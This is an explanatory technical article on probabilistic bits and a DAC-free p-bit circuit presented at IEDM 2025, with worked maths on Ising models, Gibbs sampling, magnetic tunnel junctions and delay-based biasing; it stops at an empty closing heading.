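# A probabilistic bit without analog converters: the US and Japanese design for lower-power AI chips

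## What did the researchers report, and what is a probabilistic bit?

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a hardware unit that fluctuates randomly between 0 and 1, and its input sets the odds of each value. Engineers connect p-bits into networks to work on problems with an enormous number of possible answers, such as planning delivery routes or training certain kinds of neural network. In December 2025, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Tohoku University in Japan, working with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, presented a p-bit that uses purely digital circuits to control the odds. Most earlier designs needed a digital-to-analog converter (DAC), a circuit that turns a digital number into a voltage or current. The team's paper, "DAC-Free p-bits: Asynchronous Self-Coloring and On-Chip Annealing", describes a design without one.

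The team presented the work at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a large annual conference on transistors, memories and other chip components. The engineering society IEEE (2025) held the meeting in San Francisco from 6 to 10 December. Tohoku University's *New Fully Digital Design Paves the Way for Scalable Probabilistic Computing* (2025) dates the presentation to 10 December in Japanese time, so a daytime talk in San Francisco would have been on the 9th. The paper has sixteen authors, with Kemal Selcuk listed first and Shunsuke Fukami of Tohoku and Kerem Camsari of UCSB listed last. P-bits were already an established topic at the meeting. IEEE IEDM's *Program Overview* includes a focus session called "From P-bits to Qubits", and at least two other groups gave papers on probabilistic circuits.

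Tohoku University describes the work as done "in collaboration with" TSMC, and UC Santa Barbara's *New Digital Design Facilitates Scalable Probabilistic Computing* uses much the same wording, but neither university specifies what TSMC contributed. TSMC's involvement is not evidence that it plans to manufacture the component.

Camsari's laboratory announced on 7 October 2025 that the conference had accepted the paper, in OPUS Lab's *Kemal’s IEDM paper on DAC-free digital p-bits has been accepted!* (2025). Tohoku's announcement followed on 10 December, and the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering covered the work in *Research Bits* on 16 December. Live Science reported it to a wider audience in January 2026 in *Tapping into new 'probabilistic computing' paradigm can make AI chips use much less power*. That article opens with scientists using the new component "in artificial intelligence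 (AI) chips", which goes further than the work did. The team showed a component and ran a test puzzle with 512 interacting units, but did not build an AI chip or run a language model.

Tohoku University makes three technical claims for the design. First, a digital circuit with adjustable delays sets how often each p-bit gives a 1, without a DAC. Second, many p-bits can update in parallel without a central controller, because their own timing keeps them from interfering with one another (the "self-coloring" of the title). Third, the chip can carry out annealing, a search that starts out very random and gradually settles on a good answer, when the operator changes only the timing settings and not the stored parameters. The randomness comes from a stochastic magnetic tunnel junction (sMTJ), a nanoscale magnetic device whose electrical resistance flips between two values because of heat.

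The university also says the design needs "far less area and power than alternatives", but its announcement gives no numbers for this. Live Science noted that the team had published no performance benchmarks against DAC-based p-bits.

### The rule for a single p-bit

What a p-bit has to do is a piece of mathematics, and it is the same whatever the hardware. The formulas come out simpler with the two states written as −1 and +1 in place of 0 and 1. Call the state *m* and the input *I*, where *I* can be any positive or negative number. The rule, as Camsari, Sutton and Datta (2019), in *p-Bits for Probabilistic Spin Logic*, gave it, is

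*m* = sign(tanh *I* − *r*)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, and *r* is a fresh random number, equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If *r* lands below tanh *I*, the output is +1. Otherwise it is −1. The range has length 2, and the part of it below tanh *I* has length 1 + tanh *I*, so

probability of +1 = (1 + tanh *I*) / 2

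| Input *I* | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8% |
| −0.5 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% |

With no input, the p-bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A strong input makes it behave almost like an ordinary bit. Under the same rule, the odds of +1 against −1 are *e* to the power 2*I*, where *I* is the input, so each extra 0.5 of input multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

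Machine-learning researchers had been using this rule for decades, mostly in software, under the name "binary stochastic neuron". It is the building block of the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples. Camsari and colleagues stressed that a hardware version needs a random number generator that can be tuned. A fluctuating magnet can produce 0 and 1 with equal probability, but the circuit must also shift that probability by exactly the amount set by the input. Most earlier designs used a DAC as part of this step.

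A p-bit fluctuates constantly between 0 and 1, and only the odds of each value can be controlled, whereas an ordinary bit holds its value until a circuit changes it. A p-bit also differs from a qubit, the unit of a quantum computer, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1 with amplitudes that can be negative or complex and can cancel out. A p-bit is always either 0 or 1, has ordinary positive probabilities and works at room temperature.

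The comparison with quantum computing goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman. Camsari and colleagues recount that, in the lecture where he proposed quantum computers, Feynman first described a probabilistic machine, whose output would not follow uniquely from its input. Over many runs, the machine would reach each final state about as often as nature does.

### Networks, energy and temperature

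One p-bit alone computes nothing of interest. The usefulness comes from links. Each pair of p-bits *i* and *j* has a weight *W*ᵢⱼ: a positive weight favors the two being in the same state, a negative weight favors opposite states, and zero means that there is no link. Each p-bit can also have a bias *h*ᵢ, a constant push one way or the other. The input to a p-bit is then the weighted sum of its neighbors' current states, plus its bias:

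*I*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *m*ⱼ + *h*ᵢ

Since every state is +1 or −1, working out this sum takes only additions and subtractions of the weights.

If every link has the same weight in both directions, the network is an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets made of many tiny interacting spins. Every configuration, meaning every complete assignment of states to the p-bits, then has an energy:

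*E* = −Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *m*ᵢ *m*ⱼ − Σ *h*ᵢ *m*ᵢ

The first sum counts each linked pair once. This "energy" is a score unrelated to the electricity the chip draws. It is low when the configuration fits most of the weights and biases, and high when it does not.

A p-bit network does not simply drop to the lowest score and stay there. Left to run, it visits all its configurations, each with a long-run frequency that the Boltzmann distribution gives:

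probability of a configuration = exp(−*E*/*T*) / *Z*

The effective temperature *T* sets how random the network is, and *Z* is the sum of exp(−*E*/*T*) over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In hardware, each p-bit responds to *I*/*T* instead of *I*. Papers in the field often write β for 1/*T*. The probabilities in the table above are for *T* = 1.

The tanh in the p-bit rule follows from the Boltzmann distribution. If p-bit *i* flips from −1 to +1 while all the others stay fixed, only the terms containing *m*ᵢ change, and the energy falls by exactly 2*I*ᵢ. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the odds of +1 against −1 are therefore exp(2*I*ᵢ/*T*), which are the odds the tanh rule produces. A circuit whose curve differed somewhat from tanh would still fluctuate and might still find decent answers, but in general it would no longer sample from this distribution.

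How much that matters depends on the task. In *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI*, a review from Camsari's group, Delacour, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that many rival machines for Ising problems rely on the natural dynamics of lasers or oscillators. Such machines can be good at finding low energies, but they cannot sample from a prescribed distribution, which rules them out for tasks such as training a generative model. The reviewers have a stake in p-bits, but the mathematical point holds regardless.

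### Two p-bits worked by hand

For example, two p-bits, A and B, with a single link of weight 0.5, no biases and *T* = 1, have four possible configurations. The energy is −0.5 when A and B agree, because the product of their states is +1, and +0.5 when they disagree.

| A | B | Energy | exp(−*E*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.649 | 36.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.607 | 13.4% |
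| −1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.607 | 13.4% |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.649 | 36.6% |

The entries in the exp(−*E*) column add up to *Z* = 4.51, and dividing each entry by *Z* gives the probabilities. Each p-bit still spends half its time at +1. The link between them affects only how often they agree, which is 73.1% of the time. This matches the figure for an input of 0.5 in the earlier table, because the input to A is 0.5 whenever B is at +1.

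Lowering the effective temperature makes the two linked p-bits agree more often. At *T* = 10 they agree 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected without a link. They agree 88.1% of the time at *T* = 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time at *T* = 0.1.

### Gibbs sampling

The whole table is easy to write out for two p-bits, but for 100 p-bits it would have about 10³⁰ rows, far too many to compute *Z*. A p-bit network can produce configurations with the right frequencies without computing *Z*, using a procedure called Gibbs sampling. Gibbs sampling updates one p-bit at a time. It adds up the p-bit's input from the current states of its neighbors, sets the p-bit at random according to the p-bit rule, and goes on to the next. One pass through all the p-bits is called a sweep.

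Suppose both p-bits in the two-p-bit network start at +1, and each sweep updates A and then B. In the first sweep, A has an input of 0.5 and stays at +1 with probability 73.1%. B then has an input of 0.5 if A stayed at +1, or −0.5 if A flipped. The chance that both are at +1 falls from 100% to 53.4% after one sweep, 40.2% after two and 37.3% after three, close to the 36.6% in the table. By then the starting point has almost no effect, and from then on the network's configurations occur with Boltzmann frequencies.

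Larger networks can take far longer to become independent of their starting configuration, especially at low temperature, when they can stay in one cluster of similar configurations for a long time. Special hardware is appealing mainly because it can do a great many sweeps per second.

Chowdhury, Grimaldi and colleagues (2023) noted in *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits* that, in networks with symmetric links, the order of updates does not affect the final distribution, provided that two linked p-bits never update at the same moment. This gives hardware designers a lot of freedom, though the condition is awkward to satisfy.

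The p-bit rule doesn't require symmetric links. It also runs networks with one-way links, such as Bayesian networks, which represent chains of cause and effect. The update order does matter in these networks, because causes have to update before their effects, and no energy function describes the whole network. For this reason, Chowdhury and colleagues treat the update rule as more fundamental than the energy.

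### Turning Max-Cut into an Ising model

To solve a problem by sampling, one chooses the weights so that low energy means a good answer. Max-Cut is about the simplest example. The task is to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups and are therefore "cut".

Give each node a p-bit, and let +1 stand for one group and −1 for the other. For any link, the product *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ is −1 if the link is cut and +1 if it is not, so the expression (1 − *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ)/2 equals 1 for a cut link and 0 for an uncut one. Now set the weight of every link to −1 and all biases to zero. The energy becomes the sum of *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ over all links, and for a network with *L* links

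number of links cut = (*L* − *E*) / 2

The configuration with the lowest energy is therefore the best split. If some links matter more than others, a link of importance *w* gets the weight −*w*, and the lowest-energy configuration is still the best split.

Three nodes in a triangle make a good test, because no split can cut all three links. Two of the three nodes always end up in the same group. The eight configurations fall into two kinds:

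| Split | Configurations | Links cut | Energy | Share of time at *T* = 2 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 2 | 0 | +3 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Two against one | 6 | 2 | −1 | 95.7% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Random assignment would give a best split 75% of the time, so the triangle is an easy problem, but it shows how local updates lead to a good global answer. If a node's two neighbors are both at +1, its input is −2, and it goes to −1 with probability 98.2%, cutting both of its links. If its neighbors are in opposite groups, its input is 0 and it goes to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Either result cuts two links in total.

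Bigger networks are harder to solve because the number of configurations doubles with every node, and a network can reach a split that no single move improves even though a much better one exists. Finding the lowest energy of an Ising model is NP-hard in general, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. A p-bit network doesn't remove this difficulty, but it offers a fast way to run a good randomized search.

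Researchers have run Max-Cut on very different machines. The prototype in *Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction* (2025), which also takes its randomness from sMTJs, consistently found the best answer to a weighted Max-Cut problem with 24 nodes. This is a good check that the devices work together, but 24 nodes allow only about 17 million configurations, and a laptop can try them all. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) reports a much larger machine built from networked FPGAs, which are digital chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. It performs more than a trillion p-bit updates per second and has run Max-Cut among other problems.

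Max-Cut is also a favorable test of the method, because it has no rules that an answer can break. The traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, does have such rules. In the usual translation, which Delacour and colleagues describe, a tour of *N* cities takes *N*² p-bits, one for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, so ten cities need a hundred. Most configurations of those p-bits are not valid tours, since they put one city in two places or leave another out. The programmer therefore adds terms that raise the energy whenever a configuration breaks a rule. If these penalties are too small, the lowest-energy configuration may not be a valid tour. If they are too large, they create high energy barriers between valid tours, and the network gets stuck in the first one it reaches.

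## How did earlier p-bits work, and why did they need analog converters?

The new component and many earlier p-bits get their randomness from a stochastic magnetic tunnel junction (sMTJ), a deliberately unstable version of a part that chipmakers already use in magnetic memory.

### A magnet that heat can flip

A magnetic tunnel junction is a stack of two magnetic layers separated by an insulating film, often magnesium oxide about a nanometer thick. The film is thin enough for electrons to tunnel through, a quantum effect. The fixed layer keeps its magnetic direction, while the free layer can reverse. The junction's resistance is low when the layers point the same way and high when they point in opposite directions. In *CMOS + stochastic nanomagnets*, Singh, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) used five junctions in a prototype computer. Their resistances ranged from 4.4 to 5.7 kilohms in the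 low state and from 5.9 to 7.4 kilohms in the high state.

The free layer has two preferred directions with an energy barrier between them. Memory makers want this barrier high, so that a stored bit survives for years. For an sMTJ, designers lower it by changing the size, shape or thickness of the free layer, until ordinary room heat can push the magnet over. The typical time between flips is

*τ* = *τ*₀ exp(*E*/*kT*)

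This formula gives the relaxation time, roughly how long the junction's earlier state continues to affect its current one. *E* is the height of the barrier, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T* is the device's actual temperature, which is unrelated to the effective temperature of a p-bit network. The attempt time *τ*₀ is about a nanosecond.

| Barrier | Relaxation time for *τ*₀ = 1 nanosecond |
|---|---|
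| 40 *kT* | 7.5 years |
| 17 *kT* | 24 milliseconds |
| 14 *kT* | 1.2 milliseconds |
| 5 *kT* | 0.15 microseconds |
| 2 *kT* | 7 nanoseconds |

Each extra *kT* of barrier makes the junction about 2.7 times slower, so small manufacturing differences can change its speed considerably. Singh and colleagues made their five junctions under the same conditions and measured relaxation times from 2.4 to 14.4 milliseconds. By the formula, a barrier about 12% higher accounts for that sixfold gap.

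The bottom row of the table is a rough guide, because the exponential law holds best when the barrier is well above *kT*. At very low barriers, flip time depends less strongly on barrier height. Daniel, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental demonstration of an on-chip p-bit core*, put the fastest junctions at about 5 nanoseconds, though their own was far slower, at 695 milliseconds. The fast devices have a free layer whose magnetization lies in the plane of the film. Most prototypes have used perpendicular magnetization, partly because slow flips are easier for laboratory electronics to follow.

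### From a flickering resistance to adjustable odds

A bare sMTJ has no input terminal. Camsari and two colleagues proposed the standard remedy in 2017, and Camsari and colleagues explained it in a 2019 article. The remedy is a cell that puts the junction in series with a transistor, as in a magnetic memory chip, and adds an inverter. The inverter is a two-transistor circuit that outputs 0 when its input voltage is high and 1 when it is low, so the cell has three transistors and one junction in total.

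The junction and the transistor divide the supply voltage between them. If the supply runs from −*V*/2 to +*V*/2, the voltage at the point where they meet is

*V*ₘ = (*V*/2) × (*R*ₜ − *R*ⱼ) / (*R*ₜ + *R*ⱼ)

where *R*ₜ is the resistance of the transistor and *R*ⱼ that of the junction. The voltage on the transistor's control terminal, its gate, sets *R*ₜ. Suppose the junction flips between 5 and 8 kilohms:

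| Transistor | *V*ₘ with junction at 5 kilohms | *V*ₘ with junction at 8 kilohms | Inverter output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kilohms | +0.85 | +0.76 | always 0 |
| 6.3 kilohms | +0.12 | −0.12 | flips with the junction |
| 0.6 kilohms | −0.79 | −0.86 | always 1 |

(The voltages are in units of *V*/2.) The inverter amplifies the small swings in the middle row into full digital 0s and 1s.

A junction with only two resistance values, as in this table, followed by a perfect inverter, can produce a constant 0, a random bit with equal odds or a constant 1, but not a bit that is 1 with a probability of, say, 73%. The 2017 proposal avoided this limit by using circular in-plane magnets, which let the junction's resistance fluctuate through all the values between its two extremes. The transistor's resistance then acts as an adjustable threshold, and the output is 1 whenever the junction's resistance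 is above it. Raising the gate voltage lowers the threshold, so the output is 1 more often. Memory designers want a large gap between the high and low resistances, but Daniel and colleagues found in simulations that too large a gap puts flat steps in the p-bit's response curve.

Perpendicular junctions jump between two values, yet experiments with them produced smooth curves because they work through a different effect. Electrons passing through the stack carry a preferred spin direction and exert a torque on the free layer that favors one alignment. A higher gate voltage lets more current through, which makes the junction spend longer in its high-resistance state. Yoon, Caçoilo and colleagues (2026), in *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit*, used the same mechanism in a cell built on silicon. In-plane magnets barely respond to this torque, since holding one in place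 takes about 100 to 500 microamperes, compared with 10 to 20 for a perpendicular magnet. Singh and colleagues call it "a fortunate coincidence" that perpendicular junctions follow the p-bit rule at all.

The measured fit is good. For one junction, the average resistance climbed from 10% to 90% of its range as the current rose from about 12 to 21 microamperes. The group then measured a complete p-bit, with an amplifier comparing two circuit branches in place of the inverter, and averaged its output for three minutes at each input voltage. The results followed the curve

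probability of 1 = ½ [1 + tanh(3.43 × (*V*ᵢₙ − 1.55))]

with *V*ᵢₙ in volts. This is the p-bit rule with 3.43 × (*V*ᵢₙ − 1.55) in the place of the input *I*. An input of 0 corresponds to 1.55 volts on this particular device, an input of 0.5 to 1.70 volts, and an input of 2 to 2.13 volts.

### Factoring 945 with eight p-bits

In 2019, researchers at Purdue and Tohoku universities connected eight cells of this kind into a small computer and used it to factor whole numbers. Purdue University's *‘Poor man’s qubit’ can solve quantum problems without going quantum* lists the numbers as 35, 161 and 945, and states that ordinary computers can easily solve such problems.

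Factoring can be treated as a search for the lowest energy. To factor 35, write the two unknown factors *x* and *y* in binary. Both are odd, so their last digits are 1. If each has three digits, two digits per factor remain unknown, which makes four p-bits and 16 configurations. A suitable energy is (*xy* − 35)², which is zero for 5 × 7 and 7 × 5 and positive for everything else. The review *Emerging spintronics phenomena and applications* (2020) describes a network of four p-bits that kept returning to the right answer but occasionally visited pairs such as 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. This is how a p-bit network should behave at a finite effective temperature.

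Factoring the largest number, 945, took all eight p-bits, which together have 256 configurations. That is a trivial factoring problem, but the experiment mattered because eight imperfect magnets at room temperature produced statistics close to the theoretical ones without a common clock. In *Probabilistic Computing with Stochastic Magnetic Tunnel Junctions*, Camsari, Borders and colleagues describe the lack of a clock as essential to the design, since each p-bit can update whenever its magnet flips.

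A microcontroller, rather than wires, provided the weighted links between p-bits. It read all the outputs and calculated each p-bit's next input, and a DAC turned the results into gate voltages. Multiplying out (*xy* − 35)² produces terms with up to four binary digits multiplied together, which the pairwise weights of an ordinary Ising model cannot express directly. Because a microcontroller can evaluate any formula, it could handle these terms without extra wiring.

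### Why the cell needs a converter

The 2019 computer already combined digital circuits with p-bits controlled by voltage, which made DACs hard to avoid. The weights are stored in digital memory and the neighbors' states are also digital, so ordinary digital circuits, which are fast, exact and easy to reprogram, can compute the weighted sum. But the p-bit responds to a voltage, so the circuit has to convert the sum into one. For the p-bit that Singh and colleagues measured, a sum of 0.5 requires an input of 1.70 volts, and a sum of 0 requires 1.55 volts. The output needs no converter because the inverter already delivers a 0 or 1.

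Engineers could do the sum in analog form instead. Camsari and colleagues sketched a version in which every neighbor feeds the gate through its own capacitor. The gate voltage settles at a weighted average of the neighbors' outputs, and the size of each capacitor sets the weight. Resistors can do the same. This design needs no DAC, but a new problem requires new capacitors or a network of switches to select among them. The chip's wiring also limits which p-bits can be neighbors. For a machine meant to both solve Max-Cut and train neural networks, digital weights with a DAC are more practical.

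A DAC has a limited number of output levels, which limits the probabilities a p-bit can produce. A 4-bit DAC covering inputs from −4 to +4 has 16 levels, and the two nearest to zero give probabilities of 37% and 63%, with nothing in between. With 8 bits, the corresponding pair is 49.2% and 50.8%. But more precision requires more hardware. A common type of DAC has one switched current source for each bit, each twice as strong as the one before, so an 8-bit converter needs at least eight switches and eight well-matched sources to serve a cell with three transistors.

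### The converters in a 250-junction machine

Yang, Grimaldi and colleagues (2025), in *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine*, built one of the larger machines of this general type, and its parts list shows how much of the hardware can go into conversion:

| Converters | Chips | Channels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital to analog | 16 | 256 | set the gate voltage of each junction's transistor |
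| Digital to analog | 1 | 16 | supply voltage, one channel for every 16 junctions |
| Analog to digital | 16 | 256 | read the state of each junction |

That is 33 converter chips for 250 junctions, plus an FPGA to do the sums.

This machine uses high-barrier junctions that hold their state, like those in memory chips, rather than sMTJs, and the randomness comes from pulses. For each random bit, a first pulse resets the junction to its high-resistance state. The FPGA calculates the weighted sum, the DAC uses it to set the gate voltage, and a second pulse flips the junction with a probability that depends on that voltage. Yang and colleagues chose stable junctions because they are more uniform than sMTJs, are less sensitive to their surroundings, and hold their state until the circuit has read it. The drawback is that the junction must be reset before every random bit. Both kinds of machine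 need a DAC because the probability depends on an analog voltage. The readout converters are easier to eliminate, and the team points out that the small sense amplifiers used in memory chips could replace them.

The machine factored 11,970,307, a 24-bit number, into 3,673 × 3,259. That number is much larger than the 945 factored earlier, though a laptop can still factor it easily. The problem took 444 p-bits, but the machine had only 250 junctions. A junction that starts from a reset each time can act as many p-bits in turn, so the team gave 16 junctions to each copy of the problem and ran 15 copies in parallel. The machine also ran five Max-Cut problems. At 12,500 cycles per second, the 250 junctions produced 3.125 million random bits per second.

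### What grows with the number of p-bits

Tohoku University calls DACs "bulky, power-hungry, and expensive" and says they have held back larger machines. A free-running sMTJ fluctuates constantly, so its gate needs the right voltage at every moment, and each p-bit needs its own converter channel. At the ratio on the 250-junction board, a million p-bits would take 62,500 sixteen-channel chips for the inputs alone. A practical machine wouldn't be built this way, and converters on the same chip as the p-bits could be much smaller. But their number and total area would still grow in proportion to the number of p-bits. Power use would also grow, because circuits that hold an analog voltage steady generally draw current even when the input number stays the same.

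Designers can reduce this problem without removing the DAC. Onizawa and Hanyu, who work at the same Tohoku institute as Fukami but were not part of the DAC-free team, simulated Max-Cut problems with 800 to 2,000 nodes in *A Unified Performance—Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines* (2026). They found that 3-bit or 4-bit converters are often enough to cut about 95% as many links as the best known solutions. They also had each physical p-bit, with its DAC, represent three nodes in turn. This reduces the number of converters to a third, but each node is updated a third as often and under the control of a clock. With both measures, their hardware cost score fell from 1, for a 12-bit converter at every node, to 0.22, while the cuts stayed at about 95% of the best known.

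So DACs are less of an obstacle than the press release suggests, at least for optimization. The simulations did not test whether such coarse voltages are good enough for sampling from a prescribed distribution. The cost score also deserves some caution, because its published values imply an assumption that a 12-bit converter adds exactly as much to the score as the p-bit it feeds. On that assumption, removing a 12-bit converter halves the combined score, and removing a 4-bit one lowers it by a quarter. Onizawa and Hanyu acknowledge that the model contains no real data on the area or power of DACs.

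Variation between devices adds to the problem. For the 250-junction machine, Yang and colleagues plotted the measured responses alongside a reference curve on which a change of 8 millivolts at the gate moves the probability from 50% to 73%. The junctions differed visibly, so the team stored a separate correction for each, which shifted and stretched the input before conversion. With these corrections, all the curves fell on the same S-shape. For the tabletop p-bits, Singh and colleagues had to match a resistor to each sMTJ and measure an offset for each transistor pair. An earlier version of the circuit needed its own resistor setting for every device. Differences in speed matter less in these cells, because the order of updates does not change the final distribution when links are symmetric.

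The problem gets worse as the number of devices grows, so a small prototype can understate it. If the offsets follow a bell curve, the worst of 250 devices typically lies about 3 standard deviations from the average, and the worst of a million about 5. The converters' voltage range must cover these outliers, and each doubling of the range requires one more bit to keep the steps as fine as before. The DAC therefore also corrects bad junctions, and a design without one must correct them another way.

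## How does the new circuit set the odds without a converter?

In the DAC-free p-bit, the sMTJ flips freely between high and low resistance, with no control voltage applied to it, and spends about half its time in each state. A digital circuit then turns this 50/50 stream into one with the required odds. The input stays digital throughout, so the circuit doesn't need a DAC.

Researchers at Purdue and Tohoku had already used eight of these junctions to factor 945 in 2019. The input in those cells acted on the junction and the transistor next to it, whereas in the new circuit it only changes how the digital gates process the junction's output.

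The odds depend on how long the circuit waits before combining the random bits, and on how it counts and weighs them, according to Live Science. Tohoku University describes a simple digital circuit that "gradually combines signals with controlled timing", and its diagram gives delay circuits as an example of the parts. OPUS Lab calls them "tunable delay lines". The public account, which consists mainly of a short description and three figures from the university, explains the principle but not the arrangement of the gates or the length of the delays.

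### Leaving the junction alone

A junction is easier to choose if it only has to flicker and doesn't also have to respond to an input. For example, the weak response of in-plane magnets to current becomes an advantage, because the current that reads the junction should not disturb it.

Daniels, Madhavan and colleagues made this point in *Energy-efficient stochastic computing with superparamagnetic tunnel junctions* (2019) about their own design, which also kept its superparamagnetic tunnel junctions (another name for sMTJs) unbiased and did the rest with digital logic. They wanted the junctions to respond as weakly as possible to current, and suggested that magnets whose direction lies in a plane might work better than perpendicular ones.

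Their simulated reading circuit charges two branches, one containing the junction and the other a reference resistor, and then lets both drain. The branch with the lower resistance drains faster, and a latch stores the result until the next reading. The junction's resistance was either 1.5 or 4.5 kilohms, and the reference resistor's was 3 kilohms. From commercial memory factories' data, Daniels and colleagues estimated that the reference was about 15 standard deviations from either value, so differences in resistance between devices would almost never cause a wrong reading. Similar differences shift the odds in a voltage-controlled p-bit.

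The digital part doesn't depend on magnets. Tohoku's diagram labels the random device "X", and according to the caption, the team used an sMTJ for it in this work. In principle, any source of fair random bits with a suitable speed could replace it.

### How a delay can change the odds

The following example illustrates the principle but is not the team's published circuit. A signal that is 1 half the time and a slightly delayed copy of it both feed into a logic gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

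| | Ten successive moments | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 5 |
| Copy, one step late | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 5 |
| AND | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 3 |
| OR | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 7 |

Each input is 1 half the time, but the gates can shift those odds. The length of the delay determines how often the signal and its copy disagree, and therefore how far the odds shift. With no delay, the two always agree, so both gates pass the signal on unchanged. With a very long delay, they are effectively independent, so the AND gate outputs a 1 a quarter of the time and the OR gate three quarters of the time.

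The values in between follow from the way an sMTJ flips. *Sampling from exponential distributions in the time domain with superparamagnetic tunnel junctions* (2024) describes the time the junction spends in each state as exponentially distributed, so the chance of a flip in the next instant doesn't depend on how long the junction has been in its current state. The correlation between the signal now and the signal a time *d* ago is therefore exp(−*d*/*τ*), where *τ* is the relaxation time. For a junction that favors neither state, *τ* in this strict sense is half the average time between flips.

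The signal and its copy therefore agree with probability (1 + exp(−*d*/*τ*))/2. In half of those cases both are 1, and in the other half both are 0, so

probability of 1 under AND = (1 + exp(−*d*/*τ*)) / 4

probability of 1 under OR = (3 − exp(−*d*/*τ*)) / 4

| Delay *d* | AND | OR | Equivalent p-bit input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 *τ* | 40.2% | 59.8% | ±0.20 |
| *τ* | 34.2% | 65.8% | ±0.33 |
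| 2 *τ* | 28.4% | 71.6% | ±0.46 |
| 3 *τ* | 26.2% | 73.8% | ±0.52 |
| very long | 25% | 75% | ±0.55 |

The last column gives the input *I* at which the p-bit rule produces the same odds. *I* is negative for AND and positive for OR. A digital controller could choose the gate from the sign of the weighted sum and the delay from its size. The circuit needs only two voltage levels, one for 0 and one for 1.

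One delay and one gate can't get beyond 25% or 75%, which is a narrow range. An input of −2 calls for a 1 only 1.8% of the time. More copies extend the range. If an AND gate combines the signal with *k* copies, each later than the last by *d*, then

probability of 1 = ½ × [(1 + exp(−*d*/*τ*)) / 2]ᵏ

Five copies spaced 3.6 *τ* apart bring this down to 1.8%, but the last copy arrives almost 18 *τ* late. Nine copies spaced 0.96 *τ* apart give the same odds with a total delay of less than 9 *τ*, so the designer can use more hardware to shorten the delay.

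The delay also isn't proportional to the input. Inputs of −0.1, −0.25 and −0.5 need delays of 0.22, 0.67 and 2.58 *τ*, so five times the input takes almost twelve times the delay. In the voltage-controlled cells, perpendicular junctions happened to produce the p-bit rule's S-shaped curve by themselves. A circuit that uses fair bits has to get the curve from its digital part, for instance from a stored table that assigns a delay to each sum.

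Only the ratio of the delay to the relaxation time enters these formulas. This fits how Delacour and colleagues describe the work in their review, which shares two authors with the DAC-free paper. They discuss a "tunable autocorrelation time in random number generators" as a way to control the effective temperature, where autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with its own past. They also list it among analog implementations, which makes sense because a delay is a continuous physical quantity, even when ordinary digital gates produce it.

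### Correcting for fast and slow junctions

The odds depend on the ratio of the delay to the junction's relaxation time, so a junction with a different relaxation time gives different odds at the same delay. For example, a delay of *τ* should give 34.2% from the AND gate, but a junction twice as slow gives 40.2%, because its signal has changed less by then. Doubling the delay restores 34.2%. The same correction works at every setting, so a controller could measure each junction's relaxation time once and multiply all of that junction's delays by a stored number.

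Without such a correction, the errors would be large. Singh and colleagues measured five junctions whose relaxation times differed by up to a factor of six. If all five used a delay equal to the shortest of these times, the fastest junction would give 34.2% and the slowest 46.2%. The slowest junction's result corresponds to an input of −0.08 instead of the intended −0.33, so its p-bit would act as if its links had less than a quarter of their proper strength.

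The voltage-controlled cells tolerated differences in speed but not in resistance or voltage offset, so the delay-based approach exchanges one problem for another. Its advantage is that the remedy is fully digital, whereas the corrections that Yang and colleagues stored had to reach the junctions through DACs.

The DAC-free team tested the compensation on real devices. Tohoku's figure shows measured input-output curves, before and after compensation, for p-bits whose junctions have different relaxation times. The university describes the compensated curves as uniform. This is probably the most informative result it has released about the circuit, because variation between devices usually spoils a scheme that looks good for one junction. But the announcement doesn't report the remaining error or a test across a large array, and the figure covers only differences in speed.

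Setting the odds by timing works less well when the junction favors one state. If the signal is 1 for 60% of the time, a single AND gate can produce anything from 36% to 60%, and an OR gate anything from 60% to 84%. A delay of about half of *τ* still gives 50%, but 30% now needs another delayed copy. The usual remedy is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. With two independent junctions that are each at 1 for 60% of the time, the XOR gate outputs 1 for 48% of the time, and adding junctions brings this closer to 50%. Daniels and colleagues noted that every generator based on magnetic tunnel junctions that had passed the standard randomness tests combined eight devices in this way. P-bits probably don't need bits of that quality, but if they did, eight junctions per p-bit would be a lot of extra hardware.

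The relaxation time, *τ*, also changes with temperature. By the formula for thermal flipping, if a junction has a barrier of 14 *kT* at 300 kelvin and the chip warms by 10 degrees, *τ* shrinks by about 36%, assuming the barrier itself stays the same. An AND gate set to 34.2% would then give 30.2%. With a barrier of 5 *kT*, *τ* shrinks by 15% and the gate gives 32.7%. A chip could measure its junctions again as it warms up, or use low barriers, which also make the junctions faster.

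### Other digital ways to bias fair bits

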